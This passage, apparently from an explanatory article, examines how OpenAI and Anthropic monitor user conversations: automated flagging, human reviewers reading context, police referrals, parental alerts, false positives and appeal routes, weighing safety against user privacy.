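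This is a reasonable compromise for a company with its own lawyers and cloud storage. Ordinary users have no equivalent. Their conversations stay with the provider, and they usually can't see what the monitoring has recorded about them. Under self-assessment, a harmful request gets a priority score even if Claude refuses it. That helps catch people who keep trying, but it can also give someone a record for a badly worded question that Claude refused to answer.

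### Human reviewers

OpenAI says its automated systems only flag an account or conversation, which trained staff then assess in context. The staff may read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, but their access is limited and they must follow confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation.

Reading more context makes this review fairer but also more intrusive. To decide whether one alarming sentence came from a novelist, the reviewer may have to read weeks of unrelated messages about the user's health or marriage. A former reviewer quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* said the job felt like reading people's diaries.

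The same article reports that the team was tiny and couldn't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. If that is still true, better detectors alone won't help much. A detector with higher recall sends more conversations to the same few people, and because attacks are rare, most of the extra ones will be false alarms. Urgent cases then wait longer unless the software ranks them well.

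### When the company calls the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Its stated rule is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible because someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the date.

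That flexibility would help with a threat that emerges gradually, but users can't know which combination of remarks would count as a credible threat. The figure of 200 referrals doesn't make the rule clearer, because OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no number for an earlier quarter. Presumably some referrals prevented attacks and others only frightened people by bringing police to their door, but the figure doesn't show how many did each.

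Anthropic has published less. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which the company voluntarily reported conversations to the police, and objects that it has published no threshold for doing so. In one case, a user in San Francisco had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. The company was both the possible victim and the judge of how serious the threat was, which is a good reason to write the rule down in advance, even though most people would expect a company to report a threat against its staff.

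OpenAI also has less drastic options. It can alert a parent if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, and says it shares only what the parent needs to know. Since July 2026 it has also told parents when it deactivates such an account over violence. A relative can often judge a strange remark better than a police officer, although some relatives may not be safe to tell.

### People who are wrongly flagged

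One user quoted by 新智元 objected that even a 1% false-positive rate would affect a great many innocent people at Claude's scale. That objection is correct, and Anthropic's use of human reviewers only partly answers it, because a reviewer can stop a false alarm from becoming a ban but has to read an innocent user's conversation to do so. Another user said that users should decide for themselves what is ethical, which is hard to defend for ransomware or child abuse.

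People banned by OpenAI can appeal, and the company says it reviews those appeals. Adults whom its software has mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, but this means handing over more personal information. Users have no obvious way to appeal against a more cautious answer, because they may never find out that earlier chats caused it.

OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months after that. The report is supposed to explain how the company detects and investigates these cases, with anonymised examples and data. The most useful data would be how many flagged conversations the reviewers dismissed, how many bans were reversed on appeal and what the police found after a referral.
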